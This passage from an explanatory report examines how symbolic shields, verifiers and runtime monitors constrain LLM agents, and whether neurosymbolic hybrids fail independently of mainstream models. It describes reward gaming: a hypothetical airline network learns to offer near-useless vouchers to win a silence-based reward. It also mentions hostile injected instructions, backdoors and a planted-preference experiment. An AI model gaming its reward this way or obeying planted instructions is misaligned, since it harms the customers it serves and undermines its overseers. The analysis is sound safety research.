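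The shield also needs to know which state the system is in. If a neural network supplies that information, the shield inherits any wrong concepts the network has learned, such as pedestrians read as red lights. A network with the right concepts will still make occasional errors. If it errs with probability ε in each relevant decision, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

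1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At an error rate of one in 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A robot that makes one decision a minute reaches 1,000 in less than 17 hours. To reduce the chance to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

The 63% figure counts only relevant errors, since mistaking 50 litres for 51 would not change what the shield does. It also assumes that errors are independent. If they come in runs of ten, perhaps because of fog, the same average error rate gives only about a 10% chance of any error in 1,000 decisions, but the robot then gets ten decisions in a row wrong. Adding a second detector that also errs once in 1,000 decisions would reduce the 63% to 0.1%, provided that the two detectors' errors are independent and harm requires both to be wrong at once.

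### Rules for agents that use software

Perception is easier for language-model agents that work with databases, because the database records the facts that many rules depend on. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks such an agent's plan before the agent acts and then monitors each action.

A language model drafts formal versions of a company's written policy, and people check the drafts clause by clause. For each task, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. The Dafny verifier checks that each tool call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. In one example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that none of its flights has been flown. A plan that checks only whether the passenger booked within the last 24 hours fails verification, so the agent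 must fix it before changing the reservation.

If the agent can't produce a fully verified plan within a set number of attempts, it proceeds with the best partly verified one. During execution, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan's remaining steps to find another way to proceed.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Every run with Soteria obeyed all the formal rules, compared with at most 93% of runs with any alternative method. Soteria also completed more tasks than the best alternative for every combination of model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

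The 100% compliance figure shows little more than that the monitor worked as designed, because the monitor blocks any action that would break the formal rules, and the same rules define compliance. The gain in completed tasks is more interesting, since blocking actions could easily have led to fewer completed tasks.

Other studies have found such a reduction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of formal specifications, verification and enforcement for these agents. In one of them, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. In tests reported in *ProbGuard* (2025), a household agent without monitoring completed 59% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 41%. When the monitor prioritised safety, completion fell to 10%.

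By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking actions raised task success, because rule-breaking actions on its benchmark could silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to finish. A filter's effect on usefulness seems to depend largely on whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task and can find it. Soteria's plan helps the agent find it.

These studies mostly measure mistakes by agents that are trying to do their task. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) comes somewhat closer to misalignment by using hostile instructions, which give the agent an attacker's aim. A language model with 3 billion weights proposed the actions, and no shielded run reached the prohibited state, with or without the attack. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. But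 there were few runs, and results from a model this small are weak evidence of how well a stronger one would search for permitted ways to do harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach from narrow controllers to powerful AI systems. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Each component can be more or less rigorous.

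| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law |
| Safety specification | People's intuitive judgements of the system | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

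The AI system does not have to be interpretable, because the guarantee concerns its behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers may never try the input that causes a failure. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

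The safety guarantees that symbolic limits provide can be probabilistic. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to that model, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 1,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety, while one covering ten steps guarantees about 99%.

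### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and he uses the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the lander's computer had no defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

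Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to guarantee that, for any given sequence, the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of human RNA is "just unknown".

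One commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower guarantee, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is feasible because the machine could compare each order with a list instead of simulating a pathogen's effects on the body, which nobody can yet do. However, a list provides no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it, and new viruses are a large part of what worries Dickson.

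Dickson also argues that advocates expect a failure rate of zero, even though engineers can at best estimate how often real systems fail. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the proposal does not depend on a zero failure rate and allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends it more fully in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be safe to rely on without being exact. If engineers can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, they may not need to know whether it will be 31 or 32, or to have complete data about the system's starting state. They need a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that could happen and possibly for some things that could not.

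In the water tank example, this caution can make the tank harder or even impossible to run. If engineers weren't sure of the inflow and allowed for 20 litres per second, the shield could let the valve open only when the tank held 39 litres or less. If they allowed for 40, three seconds of inflow could overflow the tank from any level, so the model would still be sound but would leave no safe way to run the tank.

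It is much harder to set limits on what a person might do than on what a valve might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the model lets people react to a message in any way, some reaction to almost any message will be harmful, and the verifier will have to reject nearly every message. In the same discussion, another critic called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations (models that include every behaviour that could occur) are feasible, but supported Ammann's suggestion to monitor systems while they run.

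She proposes monitoring as one way to handle errors in the world model. If observations depart from the model's predictions, the system switches to a more cautious controller. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next few steps. This avoids long proofs, which are weak under the formula above.

Symbolic limits on actions work best where a safe fallback exists and there is time to reach it. A car can slow down and pull over, but a chatbot can't take back a message that has already persuaded someone to hand over their savings. Ammann's example of a good simplified model is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, but she acknowledges that it has no proven limit on its error. The example shows that rough models can be useful, which Dickson doesn't dispute, but not that they can support guarantees.

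By 2026, such guarantees were still mainly a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes specification and verification in its research agenda. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system in the literature they reviewed gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. They consider specification the bottleneck, since on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of machine translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They also give seven of the field's nine main empirical claims the lowest certainty rating.

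Soteria partly implements such a system, using tool descriptions as its world model, company policy as its specification and Dafny as its verifier. But its world model covers only database operations, so if the airline's database wrongly lists a passenger's flight as not yet flown, Soteria will allow the cancellation.

### Goals that people can read

A system's aims determine which actions it takes among those its safety rules permit. In a classical planner, the goal is a few lines of text that an employee can read and correct, and the next plan will follow the corrected goal.

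A network that scores or proposes plans has no written goal that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues note that learned reward models, which predict how good people would consider an outcome, are typically not interpretable, and that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of training data fail to single out one reward function. Reasoning shortcuts involve a similar ambiguity, but about what a system's symbols mean rather than what it values. A written goal can also be wrong, and a planner will pursue it very effectively, but people can at least find the mistake by reading the goal.

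Suppose an airline uses a network to handle passengers whose flights were cancelled. A shield enforces the rules on eligibility, amounts and ticket ownership, which permit three offers. The airline wanted the network to help passengers, but trained it with a reward for each passenger who did not contact the airline again within seven days.

| Permitted offer | Passengers still satisfied after a year | Passengers silent for seven days |
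|---|---|---|
| Seat on the next morning's flight | 90% | 80% |
| Full refund | 85% | 70% |
| Voucher that becomes valid next month | 30% | 98% |

The network learns to offer vouchers, because passengers discover the drawbacks only after the seven days have passed. Every offer obeys every rule, so the shield has nothing to block. If A is the set of permitted plans and U is the score the network has learned to give them, the system chooses

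the plan a in A with the highest U(a)

The shield controls which actions are allowed (A), and training controls how the network scores them (U). If the airline forbids vouchers, the network will offer the morning flight, which in this case is also best for passengers. But with hundreds of possible combinations of flights, payments and conditions, the highest-scoring option left might well be another way of postponing complaints. A more capable network would be better at finding it. The shield interferes as little as possible, which is an advantage when the network's aims are good, but also lets the network pursue an unintended aim in any way the safety rules allow.

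The shield still limits the damage. If it blocks every offer that could cost a passenger more than their fare, the system cannot make such an offer, whatever aim it has learned. The shield is most useful against harms that are severe and easy to define, such as deleting a customer database, and much less useful against many small harms that each look like normal service.

The airline could instead let the network propose offers and have a program choose among them by an explicit goal, such as getting passengers home soonest. This removes U from the final choice, but the network can still influence the result by leaving offers out. If it proposes only vouchers, the program will choose the best voucher. The program could avoid this problem by listing every permitted offer itself, which is easy with three offers but usually not with open-ended tasks. That difficulty is why designers want a network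 to make proposals.

Someone who inspected this system would find a goal of getting passengers home and might think it explained the system's behaviour. Marra and colleagues make the related point that explanations drawn from the symbolic component can describe the symbolic computation faithfully but do not explain how the network produced the symbols. In the airline's case, the log would correctly show that the program picked the best offer it received, but not why the network never proposed the morning flight.

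The voucher habit comes from a poorly chosen reward for this one task. Unintended aims may also come from training on other tasks, since reward hacking on programming tasks sometimes leads a model to misbehave in unrelated ones. An airline that buys a general-purpose model is unlikely to foresee such an aim when it writes its rules.

### Objectives that need both components

Some requirements need both the network's judgement and the symbolic component's records. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, gives the example of an agent that must not facilitate weapons production. A language model may be able to recognise which combinations of information are dangerous, but it can't detect patterns that build up over several conversations. The agent's memory system can keep the whole history but can't assess what it means.

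A user might ask in March who sells a certain chemical, in April how to store it, and in May which equipment can process it. Each answer would seem harmless, and both components would work as intended, but the agent would have helped with all three steps.

The paper proposes training networks to look for and use the information that symbolic components hold, and designing those components to expose what the networks need. Experts in each domain would have to specify how the two should coordinate. Weapons experts, for example, might require the agent to retrieve a user's earlier questions about hazardous materials before it answers a new one.

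A program can ensure that the network always receives the earlier questions, but the network would still decide whether they are dangerous in combination, and no proof covers that decision. If users gave poor ratings to refusals during training, the network might have learned to interpret such questions as innocent. A fixed rule that blocked anyone who asked about two chemicals on a list would apply regardless of what the network had learned, but it would also block chemistry teachers and miss any chemical that wasn't on the list.

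## Whether hybrids fail independently of mainstream language models

A hybrid that makes mistakes can still improve safety if it fails in different cases from the systems people already use. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to calculate drug doses, runs a hybrid beside it, and sends every disagreement to a pharmacist. The pharmacist never sees the cases in which both systems give the same wrong dose. So the hybrid's value as a second opinion depends on both how often it is wrong and how often the two systems are wrong together.

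### How much the systems share

Many hybrids contain the same language models that people use on their own. The table lists five that have already come up.

| Hybrid | Symbolic component | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rethlas and Archon | Lean | GPT-5.4 for the informal proof; Claude Code, with some calls to Gemini, for the Lean version |
| Planning pipeline of Rosa and colleagues | planner and plan validator | GPT-4.1-mini, with further runs on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
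| Systems in the formalization gaming experiments | Lean | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| AlphaProof | Lean | its own network, trained on problems that Gemini translated |
| AlphaGeometry | geometric deduction engine | its own small network, trained only on synthetic geometry |

Ju and colleagues' system relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once. Of the five systems, only AlphaGeometry was built without a general-purpose language model.

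Mainstream models also depend on symbolic programs. Marra and colleagues call symbolic methods "already central" to the development of frontier models, which use solvers and proof checkers as tools and are trained on their results. This judgement comes from a workshop discussion rather than a measurement. If they are right, a flaw in the proof checker Lean could cause errors both in a hybrid that uses it and in a language model trained on its results.

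In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is neurosymbolic. His evidence is source code that Anthropic accidentally released in March 2026, when a routine update included a debugging file, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Marcus points to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions, which he calls "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He also counts Code Interpreter, which lets a language model run the code it writes, as neurosymbolic.

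Almost any product built around a language model would meet so broad a definition, because nearly all software consists of conditional rules. One reader commented under Marcus's essay that OpenAI used simple string matching to screen GPT-3's output, which would make even that system a hybrid. Mättas and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the symbolic part has to constrain, check or execute what the network produces. Claude Code can meet it by running tests on the code it has written, but the number of branches in a file doesn't determine whether a system qualifies.

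Claude Code's rules don't make it independent of Claude, whether or not we call it a hybrid. It will share every weakness of the underlying model that its rules and tests fail to catch. Marcus himself writes that it "still can't be trusted".

### Measuring independence

Let p and q be the rates at which two systems fail, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The rate at which both fail on the same case is

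J = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the failures are independent, ρ is zero and the probability that both systems fail is the product of their failure rates. Two systems that each fail 5% of the time then fail together in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, they fail together in 3.1% of cases, about 12 times as often. When the first system fails, the second is right 95% of the time if the failures are independent, but only 38% of the time if the correlation is 0.6.

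Failures can be correlated even if the systems have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, takes this point from Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each system fails on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each fails 5% of the time. Even if chance alone determines which hard cases each gets wrong, both fail in 2.5% of all cases, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

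Ghanem proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that shared training makes this worse, because a model that tends to produce a certain flaw will also tend to overlook it when checking work it didn't produce.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

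The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It is not a correlation of 0.6, because the correlation ρ describes how often both are wrong. The hospital needs to know both figures. If its two systems were both wrong in 3.1% of cases and gave the same wrong dose in 60% of those, about 1.9% of all cases would contain an error that the pharmacist never sees.

Some wrong answers attract models more than others, so even models that fail independently would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more agreement on wrong answers than chance would explain.

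They also looked for a way to predict which pairs share fewer errors. For each pair, they compressed answers to open-ended prompts separately and together, as a zip program would. Compressing two texts together saves little space if they have few patterns in common. They adjusted the result for how often each character occurred. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were compared by what their answers meant, the averages were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. A hospital that chose its second system because it expressed different opinions might therefore gain very little.

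Studies of program writing measure joint failure more directly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

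In this study, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors. The results may be compatible, since this study recorded which tests a program failed, and Kim and colleagues recorded which wrong answer a model chose. But together they don't give good reason to assume that models' failures will become either more or less alike as models improve.

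*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested Claude Code and four other coding agents, all of which would count as hybrids under Marcus's definition. The agents wrote 48 usable programs from one specification, and each program ran on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

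The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line. Different agents made this mistake in different languages, so a second agent would often have made it too.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

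### A hybrid and its own language model

Unlike these studies, *LINC* (2023) compares a hybrid with a language model working alone. It tested GPT-4 on logic problems from FOLIO. GPT-4 got 75.3% right when it reasoned step by step in English. The LINC hybrid, in which GPT-4 translated the problems for the theorem prover Prover9, got 72.5% right.

At least one of the two systems failed on 74 problems, and both failed on 21. The accuracy figures imply a total of about 182 problems, so if the failures were independent, both systems would have failed on about 12. The correlation between their failures is roughly 0.25.

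Sixteen of the 21 shared failures came from ambiguous or wrongly specified problems. That leaves five on sound problems, when independence would predict about six. This comparison probably makes the hybrid's failures look more independent than they are, because the paper reports checking for faulty problems only among the shared failures, and some of the other 53 problems may have been faulty too.

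The two methods tended to fail for different reasons. The hybrid often left out a fact too obvious to state, such as that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't reach the conclusion. GPT-4 alone was more likely to draw an invalid conclusion. In one case it concluded that Mike held a certain visa because he had to do something that holders of that visa have to do. When the hybrid answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 alone.

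*LINC* also tested three ways of prompting GPT-4 without the prover. Any two of these gave the same wrong answer on 52% to 56% of the problems that at least one of them got wrong. When the hybrid was compared with each of the three, the share was 14% to 22%. Adding a prover therefore changed GPT-4's failures much more than changing the prompt did.

GPT-4 is now an old model, though, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes in logic. If misreadings make up more of the remaining errors, a current hybrid may share a larger part of its failures with its own base model.

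### What different hybrids could share

If the hospital's two systems run on the same language model, they can share anything that goes wrong before the rules apply. If the model reads "1.0 mg" as "10 mg", both systems will start from the wrong number. Both could also be misled by an instruction that an attacker hides in a patient's record, or by an aim that the model learned in training. Failures caused by that aim would coincide because both systems share it. The systems need not share mistakes in calculation, since the hybrid can leave calculation to a program.

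A hybrid built on a second company's model is less likely to contain a backdoor planted in the first company's training, or an aim learned from an unusual reward used there. But Ghanem points out that having different vendors is weak evidence that two models fail independently. Companies train on much of the same public text and code, test their models on the same benchmarks, and sometimes start from a common base model or train on another model's output. Their models could therefore share popular misconceptions, readings of ambiguous sentences, and the effects of poisoned public data. In Go, the ring attack worked against programs from different developers and against a different network design.

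AlphaGeometry's training data make it differ more from mainstream language models than one vendor's model differs from another's, but it can only do geometry. A hybrid that reads doctors' notes needs some training on ordinary language.

Hybrids are most independent of language models when the step that decides has no learned component. For example, a program could calculate a drug dose by applying a published formula to the patient's weight, as entered by a nurse. Ghanem argues that, for the properties they cover, proof checkers and similar tools do not share a language model's blind spots, and that their weakness is that they cover few properties.

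The dose program can still fail together with a language model if both work from the same mistake. If the hospital's protocol gives the wrong limit for a drug, both systems may follow it. Wrong patient data would also affect both, and a rule drafted by a language model could contain that model's misunderstandings. The faulty FOLIO problems show how much of the overlap in failures can come from faults in the questions.

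### An experiment that would measure it

*LINC* measured how often a hybrid and its own base model failed together, and the newer studies compared language models or coding agents with one another. These results do not show how often a hybrid fails together with another company's language model, or whether the two would share unintended aims.

Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to five systems: models A and B alone, a hybrid of each model with the same symbolic component, and a program with no learned parts. People would have to remove ambiguous tasks beforehand, without knowing which systems failed on them. Comparing A's failures with those of the hybrid containing B, and then with those of B alone, would show how much independence the symbolic component adds beyond what changing models provides. Comparing A's failures with those of the hybrid containing A would show how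 much it adds when the model stays the same. Running A twice would show how much overlap in failures to expect between identical systems.

The researchers should count wrong answers separately from cases where a system gives no answer, because a hospital can send unanswered cases to a pharmacist. They would also need many tasks. If each system fails on 5% of 1,000 tasks, both should fail on the same task two or three times if their failures are independent, and 31 times if the correlation is 0.6. That difference is easy to detect. A correlation of 0.05 would produce about five joint failures, so detecting it would take closer to 10,000 tasks.

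A shared aim can affect choices among acceptable answers, so counting wrong answers would not reveal it. To test for one, researchers could train A to prefer one manufacturer's drugs whenever several are suitable, and measure how often each system recommends them. The hybrid that contains A would probably show the preference wherever its rules allow more than one drug. The hybrid that contains B should not, unless B had learned from A's output.
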